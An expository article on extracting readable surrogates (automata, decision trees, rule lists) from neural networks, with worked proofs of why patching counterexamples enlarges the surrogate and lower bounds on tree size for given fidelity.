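# How interpretable surrogates of neural networks grow, and become harder to read, as counterexamples are patched

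## Surrogates, fidelity and the refinement loop

A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates a trained neural network and that people can inspect in its place. A neural network computes its output through a long chain of arithmetic on learned numbers, often millions of them, and reading those numbers reveals almost nothing about what the network will do. Surrogates take forms that a person can trace by hand, such as a small state diagram, a tree of yes-or-no questions, or a list of if-then rules. Researchers often improve a surrogate by searching for an input on which it and the network disagree, repairing the surrogate there, and searching again. The repairs usually add parts. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) states that high-fidelity surrogates "often grow in complexity and lose readability".

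### Why people extract surrogates

Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, presented TREPAN, an algorithm that grows a decision tree by querying a network. On their four datasets (voting records, heart disease and two DNA tasks), neural networks classified unseen cases better than decision trees learned directly from the data. Choosing a readable model therefore meant losing performance, and extraction promised to recover some of it. Craven and Shavlik also argued that designers and users need to understand how a system reaches its decisions before they can be confident in it, and that a readable description might reveal unnoticed relationships in the data.

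Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, put more weight on finding faults in a model, which may have mistaken a correlation for a cause or absorbed a prejudice from its training data. A data scientist can look for such faults by reading one surrogate of the whole model, which is less work than checking a separate explanation for every prediction. Their method only needs to run the model on chosen inputs and observe its outputs.

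Example code for the explanation tool *ReasonX* (2026) shows the basic way to build a surrogate. It trains a network on labelled data, replaces the true labels with the network's predictions, and fits a decision tree, at most three questions deep, to those predictions.

### A DFA, a decision tree and a rule list

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) is a machine with finitely many states that reads a string one symbol at a time and then accepts or rejects it. It is defined by an alphabet, a set of states, a starting state, a set of accepting states, and a transition function that gives the next state for every pair of state and symbol. For example, a DFA with three states can recognize strings of parentheses in which every opening parenthesis is closed before the next one opens. It starts in "outside", the only accepting state. An opening parenthesis moves it to "inside", and a closing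 parenthesis moves it back. A closing parenthesis read in "outside", or an opening one read in "inside", sends it to "failed", which it never leaves. This DFA accepts () and rejects (()). Allowing a second level of nesting requires a fourth state, and nesting to depth *d* requires *d* + 2 states.

In the decision trees that Bastani and colleagues define, each internal node tests whether one feature is at most some threshold and sends the input left or right, and each leaf holds an output. An invented tree for diabetes risk might first test whether the patient is 50 or younger. If so, the output is "low". If not, a second node tests whether the body mass index is 30 or less, and the output is "low" if it is and "high" if it isn't. That tree has two internal nodes, three leaves and a depth of two.

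A rule list is a sequence of if-then rules ending in a default. The first rule that fits decides the output. The same invented model can be written as two rules and a default, with exactly the same outputs as the tree: if age is at most 50, low; else if body mass index is at most 30, low; else high.

### Fidelity, and how it differs from accuracy

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which surrogate and network give the same output. For a network *f*, a surrogate *g* and a distribution *D* of inputs,

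$$\text{fidelity}_D(g,f) = \Pr_{x \sim D}\,[\,g(x) = f(x)\,].$$

Researchers estimate fidelity by counting how often the surrogate and the network agree on a finite test set. Some report a related score instead, such as R² for numerical outputs (the share of the variation in the network's output that the surrogate reproduces), so figures from different papers are not always directly comparable.

The subscript *D* matters because a surrogate can match its network much better on some inputs than on others. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network on California house prices, using only the middle 80% of the income range, and fitted a linear surrogate to it. The surrogate matched the network with an R² of about 0.65 within that range, but only 0.289 in the poorest tenth, which the training data excluded. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions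 in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, found a similar drop in small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, trained on nested brackets. They compressed some of a transformer's internal vectors to as few as four dimensions. The compressed model still made nearly 100% of the same predictions on bracket patterns familiar from training, but diverged considerably from the original on unfamiliar ones. These compressed models are not surrogates a person could read, but their fidelity is measured in the same way.

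Fidelity is independent of *D* only when two models agree on every possible input, which gives a fidelity of 1 under all distributions. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) call such models functionally equivalent in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, a study of how attackers copy models.

Counterexamples, inputs on which the surrogate and network disagree, can be extremely rare. Jagielski and colleagues describe small networks whose output differs from zero on at most a fraction *p*<sup>−*k*</sup> of the input space, where *p* is the number of values each feature can take and the network's width is 3*k*. With ordinary 8-bit pixels *p* is 256, so for *k* = 3 that is one input in about 17 million. A surrogate that always outputs zero would be almost perfect under a uniform distribution, and a test set of 10,000 random inputs would have roughly one chance in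 1,700 of containing a counterexample. If a better search finds one and someone adds a branch to handle it, the surrogate grows but its measured fidelity stays at 100%. The patch may still be worthwhile, since the rare input may be what matters most in a safety review.

Fidelity is a surrogate's agreement with the network, while accuracy is its agreement with the true labels, and a surrogate can do well on one and badly on the other. A faithful surrogate repeats the network's errors. On Craven and Shavlik's heart-disease data, the network was right on 84.5% of test cases, the extracted tree was right on 81.8%, and the two agreed on 94.1%. When the two models agree, they are both right or both wrong, so their accuracies can differ by at most the share of cases on which they disagree, here 5.9 points. Even so, a surrogate can match the network much better than it matches the data. In Eshbaugh's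 test on medical insurance costs, a linear surrogate matched the network with an R² of 0.92 but matched the true costs with only 0.67. A linear model trained directly on the data reached 0.78, so someone who wanted to learn about insurance costs would have done better to read that model than the surrogate.

Agreement on outputs also does not show whether the two models reach them in the same way, as *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) points out.

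### The refinement loop

The refinement loop is the cycle of finding a counterexample, patching the surrogate and searching again. It has four steps:

1. Propose a surrogate that fits the network's answers so far.
2. Search for an input on which the proposal and the network disagree.
3. Patch the surrogate so that it gives the network's output on that input.
4. Repeat until the search finds nothing, or until the run hits a limit on time or size.

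Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, ran this loop on networks that read strings symbol by symbol. They proposed and patched surrogates with L*, Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning a DFA from such answers. One of their networks had learned to recognise balanced parentheses with letters scattered among them. Each DFA that L* proposed handled nesting up to some depth, and each counterexample extended that depth by one level. A DFA that only counts depth needs one more state for each level. Late in the run, the search found an unbalanced string that the network wrongly accepted, although it had classified some 44,600 training strings without error. To stay faithful to the network, the surrogate then needed extra structure to reproduce this mistake.

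Splitting a leaf patches a decision tree. TREPAN does not respond to single counterexamples, but it also grows the tree where the tree and network disagree. It scores each leaf by multiplying the fraction of inputs that reach it by the fraction of those on which the tree and network disagree, then splits the leaf with the highest score. The score is also the most disagreement that splitting the leaf can remove. The simplest way to patch a rule list is to add a rule above the one that gave the wrong output.

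Weiss and colleagues searched for counterexamples by comparing the proposed DFA with a second, rougher automaton, which they built by grouping the network's internal states into a finite number of clusters. Wherever the two automata disagreed, they checked the network's output. If it contradicted the proposed DFA, they had a counterexample. Otherwise the clusters were too coarse, and they refined them. With 400 seconds per run on one parentheses network, this search produced a DFA that reached depth 8 and agreed with the network on 99.98% of the training strings, compared with depth 2 and 87.12% for random sampling.

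Random sampling does have the advantage of a guarantee. da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, draw

$$n(i) = \frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + i\ln 2\right)$$

random inputs at the *i*-th search and stop if none is a counterexample. If the surrogate is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs, the chance that all *n*(*i*) samples miss the problem is at most δ/2<sup>*i*</sup>, and those chances add up to no more than δ over the whole run. With ε and δ both at 0.05, the first search takes 74 samples and the tenth takes 199. The guarantee covers only the distribution that supplies the samples, and it permits any disagreement rarer than ε.

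Da Silva and Yovine's main experiment shows how much the choice of inputs can affect a surrogate's size. The network was a transformer trained on balanced parentheses, and the surrogate was a tree automaton, a relative of the DFA that reads nested structures instead of flat strings. When the learner treated all malformed strings as rejected, the surrogate had 2 states. When the learner also queried the network on malformed strings, the network accepted 9,535 of 12,001 such queries, and the surrogate grew to 53 states. Yet the grammars derived from the two automata agreed on every well-formed string in the comparison sample. The other 51 states only make the surrogate harder to read for someone interested solely in well-formed input, but they contain the main finding for anyone who wants to know what the network does with malformed input.

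A search that finds no counterexample does not prove that a surrogate is equivalent to the original model. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, distinguish surrogates that match the original on a finite sample from those that match it on every input, and most surrogates in use are of the first kind. Checking for a match on every input is hard in general. Even deciding whether one decision tree is equivalent to a given collection of voting trees is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

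Many runs end at the limit instead. Weiss and colleagues report that some networks can take more than 30,000 states to reach full convergence. One of their networks had learned to recognise simple email addresses and scored 100% on both its training set and its 2,000-string test set. The search soon found that it wrongly accepted 25.net. L* had reached 134 states after 178 seconds, and the next refinement never finished.

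### Measuring size

Readability is how well a person can follow a surrogate and answer questions from it, and only tests on people measure it directly. Most papers count the surrogate's parts instead. Craven and Shavlik called comprehensibility "problematic to measure" and counted internal nodes and symbols. Each common count can mislead in a different way.

| Measure | What it counts | Where it can mislead |
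|---|---|---|
| States | Situations a DFA can be in | Ten states that count nesting depth express one idea; ten states with no pattern may need ten explanations |
| Transitions | Arrows between states | With 28 symbols every state has 28 arrows, but a diagram can often merge most of them |
| Leaves | End points of a tree | A person tracing one input sees only one path |
| Depth | Questions on a tree's longest path | A tree of depth 10 can have 11 leaves or 1,024 |
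| Rules | Lines in a rule list | Rule 20 applies only if the nineteen above it do not |
| Conditions | Single tests inside rules or splits | A test on age counts the same as a test on an obscure laboratory value |

Different measures of size can also rank the same trees differently. On the heart-disease data, TREPAN's trees had fewer internal nodes than those of C4.5, a standard tree-learning program (an average of 11.8 against 17.5), but more symbols (20.8 against 17.5). This is because TREPAN allows splits of the form "at least *m* of these *n* conditions hold", which count as one node each, while the symbol count includes every condition.

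### The size–fidelity curve

A size–fidelity curve plots a surrogate's fidelity against its size. Bastani and colleagues measure size in nodes and plot a curve for each of three tree-building algorithms. Their own algorithm has the highest fidelity at every size plotted. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) measure size by depth and number of leaves. In their toy example, a tree of depth 5 with 7 leaves agrees with the original model on 92% of inputs. They also describe how a surrogate that covers a smaller region of the input space can reach higher fidelity at the same size, or the same fidelity at a smaller size, but describes less of the network.

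Vidal and Ferry write the general problem of choosing a point on the curve as minimising *L*(*g*, *h*) + λ*R*(*g*), where *L* measures how badly the surrogate *g* matches the original model *h*, *R* penalises size, and λ sets how much mismatch is acceptable to save a unit of size. Increasing λ moves the solution along the curve from a large, faithful surrogate to a small, rough one.

The best fidelity achievable within a size limit never falls as the limit rises, because a larger limit still permits every smaller surrogate. In an actual refinement loop, however, fidelity can fall as the surrogate grows. Weiss and colleagues noticed that long counterexamples often made the DFA much larger without improving it on other strings, so they always returned the shortest one available. Even so, their 134-state DFA for the email network did little better than chance on the training strings. How many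 more states, leaves or rules does each further point of fidelity require, and at what size can a person no longer use the surrogate to answer questions about the network?

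## Proofs about automata: why each counterexample adds states

For DFAs, part of the growth is provable. L*, the learning algorithm that Weiss and colleagues used in their refinement loop, adds at least one state every time it repairs a DFA. If the DFA reaches exact agreement with the network, it has the fewest states that can reproduce the network's behaviour.

In an invented example, a network reads strings that contain only the letter a and should accept those whose length is a multiple of 4, including the empty string. A DFA with four states can do this by counting letters and starting again after every fourth. The trained network's only error is that it also accepts the string of length 6.

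### How L* builds a DFA

L* uses membership queries, which return the network's output on one string, and equivalence queries, which check whether a proposed DFA agrees with the network on every string and return a counterexample if it doesn't. Running the network answers a membership query. The refinement loop replaces equivalence queries with a search for counterexamples. The proofs below assume that this search always finds a counterexample if there is one, and in the example it returns the shortest.

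L* keeps the answers in an observation table. Each row represents a prefix, the part of a string that the network has already read, and each column represents a suffix that might follow. A cell contains 1 if the network accepts the prefix followed by the suffix, and 0 otherwise. L* treats prefixes with identical rows as the same state.

The table starts with one row and one column, both labelled with the empty string, and its single cell contains 1. To find where each transition leads, L* tests each prefix with one more symbol added. The network rejects a, so the row for a contains 0. No existing row matches it, so the DFA would have no state to move to. L* therefore adds a as a row of its own, which is called closing the table. The next extension, aa, also gives 0 and matches the row for a. L* can now propose a hypothesis, a DFA with two states that accepts only the empty string.

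The search returns aaaa, which the network accepts. *Angluin's algorithm for learning a Finite Automaton* (Reid and Cao, 2023) describes the original version of L*, which adds the counterexample and all its prefixes as rows. The rows for aa and aaa both contain 0, so they should be the same state. But adding one more a to each gives aaa, which the network rejects, and aaaa, which it accepts. L* therefore adds the suffix a as a column to distinguish the two prefixes. The same check then finds a conflict between a and aa, and L* adds the column aa.

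| Prefix | followed by nothing | followed by a | followed by aa |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| aa | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| aaa | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| aaaa | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All five rows differ, so the second hypothesis has five states. The extension aaaaa has the same row as aaa, so the fifth state leads back to the fourth. This DFA accepts length 0 and every even length from 4 onward. The last cell in the table records the network's error at length 6, and the smallest DFA that fits the table includes that error in a repeating pattern.

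The next counterexample is a<sup>10</sup>, a string of ten a's, which the DFA accepts and the network rejects. L* adds the string's prefixes as rows, then adds four more columns to resolve the conflicts. The table then has eleven different rows, so the third hypothesis has eleven states. It agrees with the network on every string.

If the inputs are the strings of length 0 to 99, all equally likely, the three hypotheses, with 2, 5 and 11 states, have fidelities of 75%, 77% and 100%. The four-state DFA the designers intended would have a fidelity of 99%, but L* never proposes it. By the time the table distinguishes four states, it already contains the network's answer for length 6, which the four-state DFA contradicts. Without the error, L* would have proposed the four-state DFA right after the first counterexample.

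### Why a counterexample always costs a state

Any DFA that reproduces a table with *k* different rows needs at least *k* states, because two prefixes that lead to the same state give the same result after every suffix and so have identical rows. The hypothesis has exactly *k* states, so no smaller DFA fits the table. It is also the only DFA of its size that fits, because each different row corresponds to one state and the rows of the one-symbol extensions determine all the transitions. Reid and Cao prove both facts for any table that L* has closed and cleared of conflicts.

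When L* adds a counterexample to the table, the next hypothesis fits the larger table, so it also fits the old one, which is part of it. It differs from the old hypothesis, which gives the wrong output on the counterexample. The old hypothesis was the only DFA with *k* or fewer states that fitted the old table, so the new one must have at least *k* + 1 states.

The same argument also limits the growth. Let *N* be the number of states in the minimal DFA for the network's behaviour. That DFA fits every table of the network's answers, so no hypothesis has more than *N* states, and a hypothesis with *N* states must be the minimal DFA. Each wrong hypothesis is larger than the one before and has at most *N* − 1 states, so there are at most *N* − 1 wrong hypotheses. In the example, the limit is 10 wrong hypotheses, and L* made only 2.

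Some targets do reach the limit. In *Lower Bounds for Active Automata Learning*, Kruger, Garhewal and Vaandrager proved that L#, a newer learner, needs *N* − 1 equivalence queries in the worst case. Their proof is for machines that produce an output at every step, but they expect such results to carry over to DFAs. They also describe a version of L# that tries all continuations up to a fixed length. If these distinguish every pair of states, it finds the whole machine without any counterexamples. So a better learner can reduce the number of rounds, but an exact DFA still needs all *N* states.

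The number of membership queries grows faster than the number of states. The University of Oxford lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* give a limit of *N*²(1 + *s*) queries for filling the table, where *N* is the number of states and *s* is the number of symbols in the alphabet. For the 134-state DFA from the email network, which has 38 symbols, the limit is about 700,000.

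### One suffix is enough

L* doesn't have to add every prefix of a counterexample. *An Abstract Framework for Counterexample Analysis in Active Automata Learning* (Isberner and Steffen, 2014) credits Rivest and Schapire with showing that one well-chosen suffix guarantees progress. The method for finding that suffix gives a second, more direct proof that every counterexample adds a state.

When the five-state hypothesis DFA reads its counterexample a<sup>10</sup>, each letter takes it to a state labelled with the prefix that first led L* to create that state. At any point, we can replace the part of the string read so far with the current state's label, leave the rest unchanged, and run the network on the result. If nothing has been replaced, the string is still a<sup>10</sup>, which the network rejects. If the whole string has been replaced, only the label of the state where the DFA ends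 is left, and both the network and the DFA accept it. The network's answer must therefore change somewhere in between.

The network's answer changes at the fifth letter. There the DFA returns to the state labelled aaa, so it treats aaaaa and aaa as equivalent. But when five more a's are added to each, the network rejects the first string (length 10) and accepts the second (length 8), so the suffix aaaaa shows that the two prefixes need separate states. A binary search finds the change in about log₂ *m* membership queries for a counterexample of length *m*, or about four for a<sup>10</sup>.

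Adding one suffix at a time has a small drawback. It can leave conflicts in the table, and then the hypothesis may not be the smallest possible. In a run in the University of Oxford notes, the target accepts strings in which the number of b's leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The first hypothesis has one state and accepts nothing. The second has two states and still accepts nothing, so the same counterexample, bbb, refutes both. The number of states still rises by at least one per round and never exceeds *N*.

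Other learners store the suffixes in a discrimination tree, introduced by Kearns and Vazirani. Each leaf stands for one state. A counterexample splits one leaf into two, as *Active Automata Learning with Adaptive Distinguishing Sequences* (2019) illustrates, and so adds exactly one state. L* applies each new column to every row, so it could go from five states to eleven in one round. A tree-based learner that starts with one state would need ten rounds to reach eleven. The maximum number of states is the same for both, because any two leaves hold prefixes that the network distinguishes, as *Tree-Based Adaptive Model Learning* (2022) explains.

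### When the loop need never end

The size of *N* depends only on which strings the network accepts. Call two strings *u* and *v* equivalent if no continuation makes the network accept one and reject the other. With *L* for the set of accepted strings,

$$u \sim v \iff \text{for every string } z:\; uz \in L \Leftrightarrow vz \in L.$$

This relation sorts all strings into classes. John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957 that a DFA can recognise *L* if and only if the number of classes is finite, a result now called the Myhill–Nerode theorem. The minimal DFA then has one state for each class. Marzouk (2020), in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, uses the theorem to study extraction from recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time.

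*Optimizing Automata Learning via Monads* (2017) points out that an infinite table with every string as both a row and a column would have exactly one distinct row per class. L* fills in a finite part of this table. That part may not yet include a suffix that separates two classes, so L* can merge them, but it can never split one class into two.

A set of strings is called regular if it has finitely many classes. Many simple sets aren't regular, and the standard example is balanced parentheses with no limit on nesting. Three closing parentheses complete a string of three opening ones, but not a string of two or four. Each depth is therefore its own class, so there are infinitely many classes. If a network had learned this rule perfectly, every DFA would fail at some depth, and a search that kept finding such failures would add states forever. Khmelnitsky, Haddad and colleagues (2022) set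 a maximum number of rounds for this reason in *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L\* Algorithm in Presence of Noise*.

A recurrent network running on a real computer has only finitely many internal states. If it carries 100 numbers of 32 bits each from one symbol to the next, it can be in at most 2<sup>3200</sup> states. Its behaviour is therefore regular and the loop must eventually end, but a limit with 964 digits doesn't guarantee a result small enough to read.

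### The price of one exceptional word

The invented network needed seven states more than its designers intended, all because of one error. The theorem explains why, and also gives a general bound. Suppose a DFA with *N*<sub>0</sub> states describes a network's behaviour except on one word *w*, of length *m*. If a string isn't a prefix of *w*, no continuation can turn it into *w*, so the exception makes no difference to anything that follows. All such strings still fit into the original *N*<sub>0</sub> classes. Only the prefixes of *w* can form new classes, and there are *m* + 1 of them, counting the empty string and *w* itself. Therefore

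$$N \le N_0 + m + 1.$$

With *N*<sub>0</sub> = 4 and *m* = 6, the bound is 11, and the example reaches it. Each length from 0 to 6 is a different number of letters away from the network's error, so each needs its own state. From length 7 on, the error has passed and the DFA needs only the usual loop of four states. The exact DFA is therefore a chain of seven states leading into that loop. If the error were at length 60, the chain would have 61 states and the DFA 65, again to correct the output on a single string.

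Carrasco and Forcada (2002) reach the same count in *Incremental Construction and Maintenance of Minimal Finite-State Automata*, which deals with adding words to an electronic dictionary or removing them. Their algorithm creates one new state for each prefix of the word, then deletes old states that no string can reach any more and merges new states that duplicate existing ones. The increase is often well below the maximum. In their examples, adding "bra" to a six-state automaton gives seven states, and then removing "baba" gives nine, so the increases are one and two, where the bound allows four and five.

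Exceptions can also share prefixes, and each shared prefix counts only once. A second error at length 10 in the invented network would bring the DFA to 15 states, only four more than before, because the chain already covers the first seven lengths. Exceptions that begin differently share few prefixes, so together they add close to the sum of the states each would add alone.

The bound helps to explain why Weiss and colleagues return the shortest counterexample they can find. A disagreement may be an isolated error or one instance of a general rule, and the search has no way to distinguish the two. If it is isolated, the length of the string limits how many states it adds, to at most 4 for a string of length 3 but up to 31 for a string of length 30. If it is part of a general rule, a short instance will often reveal the rule as well as a long one. Long counterexamples also fill the original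 table with extra rows. The binary search avoids most of those rows but not the extra states, which any exact DFA would need.

Choosing short counterexamples changes the order in which L* processes the errors, and so changes the DFA it has built when time runs out. It doesn't make the final, exact DFA any smaller, since that DFA has to reproduce the errors on long strings too.

### Every state has a reason

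Weiss and colleagues conclude from the way L* works that concrete inputs to the network justify every separate state in the extracted DFA. For any two states, the table contains a suffix after which the network gave different answers. To check that the eleven-state DFA needs separate states for aaa and aaaaa, a reader can add five a's to each and run the network on both strings. It accepts one and rejects the other. The table's seven columns separate all 55 pairs of states in this DFA.

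So when the DFA grows, it is because the network's behaviour is that complicated. Methods that build an automaton by dividing up the network's internal states don't guarantee this. Weiss and colleagues note that a bad division can create needless complexity that remains even after minimisation, which merges equivalent states.

A justified state isn't necessarily useful, though. The seven extra states in the example are all justified, but together they raise fidelity on strings of length 0 to 99 only from 99% to 100%. The proofs show that no smaller DFA matches the network on every string, but they don't rule out a much smaller one that matches it on nearly all of them.

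The property also holds only if the counterexamples are true ones, meaning strings on which the network and the proposed DFA disagree. Weiss and colleagues ensure this by checking the network's output wherever their rougher automaton contradicts the proposal. If a learner skipped that check and recorded the rough automaton's wrong answer for a string of 20 symbols, it would learn an exception that the network doesn't have, and could add up to 21 states that aren't needed to match the network on any input. Recording the network's real answer would keep the table correct, but the false counterexample might then add no new information, and L* could keep proposing the same DFA indefinitely.

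## Proofs about trees and rules: the price of each extra digit of fidelity

Patching one exceptional word in a DFA can add as many states as the word has prefixes. How much an exception enlarges a decision tree depends on the number of features. If the network's decision boundary runs at an angle to the feature axes, no finite number of patches can make the tree match it exactly, and each extra digit of fidelity, from 99% to 99.9% and so on, makes the tree at least ten times larger.

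### The cost of one patch

Bastani and colleagues point out that the tests on the path to a leaf of a tree reduce to at most one lower and one upper limit per feature, so each leaf covers a box. Suppose the network disagrees with a leaf throughout a smaller box strictly inside it. In *d* dimensions the smaller box has 2*d* faces, and each split can form only one of them, so the patch takes 2*d* splits. These splits replace the leaf with 2*d* + 1 leaves, one with the new output and the rest with the old one.

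The invented diabetes tree outputs "low" for everyone over 50 with a body mass index of at most 30. Suppose the network outputs "high" for people aged 61 or 62 with an index between 27 and 28. Patching the tree takes four splits, which increases its leaves from three to seven. An exception bounded above and below in each of 20 features would take 40 splits. An exception that reaches the edge of the leaf, or that ignores some features, needs fewer. A learner can use fewer splits than the exception needs, but it then also changes the output outside the exception, where the old output may have been right.

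In a rule list, the same patch adds one rule at the top, "if age is 61 or 62 and body mass index is between 27 and 28, high." But every later rule now applies only where the new one doesn't. For example, "if body mass index is at most 30, low" no longer holds for everyone who fails the age test. To find where it still holds, a reader has to cut the exception out of the rule's region, which leaves up to 2*d* boxes, the same ones the tree would have shown as leaves.

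The saving also shrinks if we measure the length of the whole description instead of only counting rules. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) estimates that a tree with *n* nodes requires on the order of *n* log *n* bits, and a list of *r* rules with *l* conditions each requires on the order of *rl* log(*rl*). A patch adds at most 4*d* nodes to the tree and at most 2*d* conditions to the list, so both descriptions grow roughly in proportion to *d*, the number of features.

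### The diagonal

Suppose a network takes two numbers between 0 and 1, *x* and *y*, and outputs 1 when *y* exceeds *x*. All points in the unit square are equally likely. The network's boundary is the diagonal of the square, which a tree that tests one feature at a time can only approximate with a staircase.

Divide the square into *k* vertical strips of equal width, and split each strip once, at the height where the diagonal crosses its middle. The tree has *L* = 2*k* leaves. In each strip it is wrong on two small triangles, each with two sides of length 1/(2*k*) and so an area of 1/(8*k*²). The total error is

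$$2k \cdot \frac{1}{8k^2} = \frac{1}{4k} = \frac{1}{2L}.$$

| Fidelity | Leaves | Depth of a balanced tree |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2 | 1 |
| 99% | 50 | 6 |
| 99.9% | 500 | 9 |
| 99.99% | 5,000 | 13 |

No other tree with single-feature tests does better at the same size. If a leaf contains a piece of the diagonal with horizontal width *a*, it must contain the whole square of side *a* that has that piece as its diagonal. The network outputs 1 on half of this square and 0 on the other half, so any single output for the leaf is wrong on an area of at least *a*²/2. The widths of all the pieces add up to 1, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are equal. With *L* leaves, the error is at least *L* × (1/*L*)²/2 = 1/(2*L*).

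A refinement loop gets less fidelity from the same number of leaves than re-spacing all the strips would, because it keeps its old splits. Going from 25 strips to 26 and re-spacing them all adds two leaves and raises fidelity by 0.038 percentage points. Adding two splits inside one existing leaf raises it by at most 0.013 points.

With more features, the tree grows faster as fidelity rises. Suppose the network has three inputs and outputs 1 when the third exceeds the average of the other two. The same construction divides the cube into *k* × *k* columns and splits each once, which gives 2*k*² leaves and an error of 1/(6*k*). Reaching 99% fidelity takes 578 leaves, and reaching 99.9% takes 55,778. With *d* features in the same pattern, each extra digit of fidelity multiplies the number of leaves by about 10<sup>*d*−1</sup>, which is a billion for ten features.

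Rao derives a similar figure for networks with numerical outputs by cutting the input space into small cubes and giving the surrogate one constant value in each. If the network's outputs for any two inputs differ by no more than the distance between those inputs, a surrogate accurate to within 0.1 everywhere needs at most 64 cubes with two features and about a trillion with ten. A network that relies on only a few of its features needs far fewer.

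A tree with slanted splits, which can test whether *y* − *x* is positive, matches the first network perfectly with two leaves. The three-input network also needs only one such split. But a slanted split can itself be hard to read. The diabetes data that Bastani and colleagues used has 384 features, so a single slanted split on it could involve a weighted sum of 384 terms.

### Converting a whole network

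A tree with slanted splits can reproduce an entire network exactly. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) gives a general method, which is simplest for ReLU networks. Each hidden neuron in a ReLU network computes a weighted sum and outputs it if it is positive (the neuron is "on") or outputs zero otherwise ("off"). Once we know which neurons are on, the rest of the calculation is a single linear formula.

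The tree has one level for each hidden neuron, and each node on that level tests whether the neuron is on. The tests above a node determine the states of the earlier neurons, so the node's test can be written in terms of the original inputs. Each leaf holds the linear formula for its combination of states.

For example, suppose the first neuron of a small network computes *x* − *y*, and the second adds *y* to the first neuron's output and subtracts 0.5. The network outputs 1 if the second neuron is on. The tree first tests whether *x* exceeds *y*. If it does, the first neuron passes on *x* − *y*, and the second test is whether *x* exceeds 0.5. If it doesn't, the first neuron passes on zero, and the second test is whether *y* exceeds 0.5. The second neuron becomes two different nodes, and the tree has four leaves.

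A network with *n* hidden neurons gives a tree of depth *n* with up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> leaves. Aytekin notes that 64 neurons in the first layer already give 2<sup>64</sup> branches, but many branches may be impossible to reach. Aytekin trained a network with four hidden neurons to compute *x*² and obtained a tree with 16 leaves. Removing redundant tests, such as whether *x* is below 0.32 when it is already below −1.16, left only five. The boundaries between these leaves, at −1.16, 0.11, 0.32 and 1, showed that the network had missed the symmetry of *x*².

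The number of reachable branches depends heavily on the number of inputs. With two inputs, each first-layer neuron draws a line across a plane, and 64 lines divide a plane into at most 2,081 regions. With 64 or more inputs, all 2<sup>64</sup> combinations of active and inactive neurons can occur. In *Locally Constant Networks*, Jaakkola and Lee show that *M* neurons can represent a tree with slanted splits and 2<sup>*M*</sup> leaves, so the exponential growth is sometimes unavoidable. The network stays small because all regions of the input space share the same neurons, while a tree needs a separate copy of a test on every branch that uses it.

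Later work tries to keep the conversion manageable. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) converts ReLU controllers into trees whose tests divide the input space into smaller convex regions. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) build only the branches that training examples reach. Extrapolating from their timings, they estimate that converting a network with 10,000 hidden neurons would take 3 to 30 minutes and 31 to 630 GB of memory, compared with about 10<sup>49</sup> years for an older algorithm. The smaller tree matches the network exactly on the branches it has, but an input with a new combination of neuron states needs a new branch, so the tree can grow as new data arrives. Monke and colleagues call their trees "possibly too complex to understand" and use them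 to calculate how much each feature matters.

Exact conversion also reproduces more of the network than fidelity requires. In the two-neuron example, the network outputs 1 whenever either input exceeds 0.5. A tree with three leaves and no slanted splits can do the same by testing whether *x* exceeds 0.5 and, if not, whether *y* does. The converted tree also has to test which input is larger, because the second neuron's value is *x* − 0.5 in one case and *y* − 0.5 in the other.

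*A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks* (Kumar, 2026) studies the opposite setting, where a network imitates a tree, and proves that matching scores can require far more complexity than matching decisions. The paper considers very wide networks with one hidden layer and measures complexity by, roughly, the total size of the weights. Such a network can match a tree's decisions on a box exactly, with finite complexity, by applying a threshold to a smooth score. It would need infinite complexity to match the tree's sudden jump from 0 to 1 in the score itself.

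### Parity, a function with no small tree

The parity function takes *n* bits and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. A ReLU network can compute it with about *n* hidden neurons. The network adds up the bits, and its output zigzags between 0 and 1 as the sum rises. Lyu, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Role of Depth, Width, and Tree Size in Expressiveness* that a decision tree with *L* leaves gets at least (2<sup>*n*</sup> − *L*)/2 of the 2<sup>*n*</sup> inputs wrong.

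For bits, the reason is short. If the path to a leaf leaves even one bit untested, flipping that bit changes the parity but not the leaf, so the leaf is wrong on exactly half of its inputs. Only a leaf that tests every bit can be entirely right, and it covers a single input. With all inputs equally likely, the fidelity is therefore at most

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{L}{2^{n+1}}.$$

For the parity of 20 bits, a tree with 1,000 leaves can't exceed 50.05% fidelity, and 99% takes more than a million leaves. Even the first few points above 50% take many leaves, whereas on the diagonal the first few leaves achieve most of the fidelity and only the last few points take many.

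Yet parity is easy to explain with a DFA that reads the bits one at a time, which needs only two states, "even so far" and "odd so far". Lyu and colleagues also describe a chain of small trees, each of which passes its output to the next as an extra feature. For 20 bits, the chain needs at most 400 parameters, while a single tree needs over 500,000 even if it is allowed to be wrong on a quarter of inputs.

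Combining trees doesn't always help, however. In *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, Telgarsky (2016) constructs networks with about *k*³ layers and a constant number of neurons per layer. Boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many trees, need at least on the order of 2<sup>*k*³</sup> nodes in total to approximate these networks.

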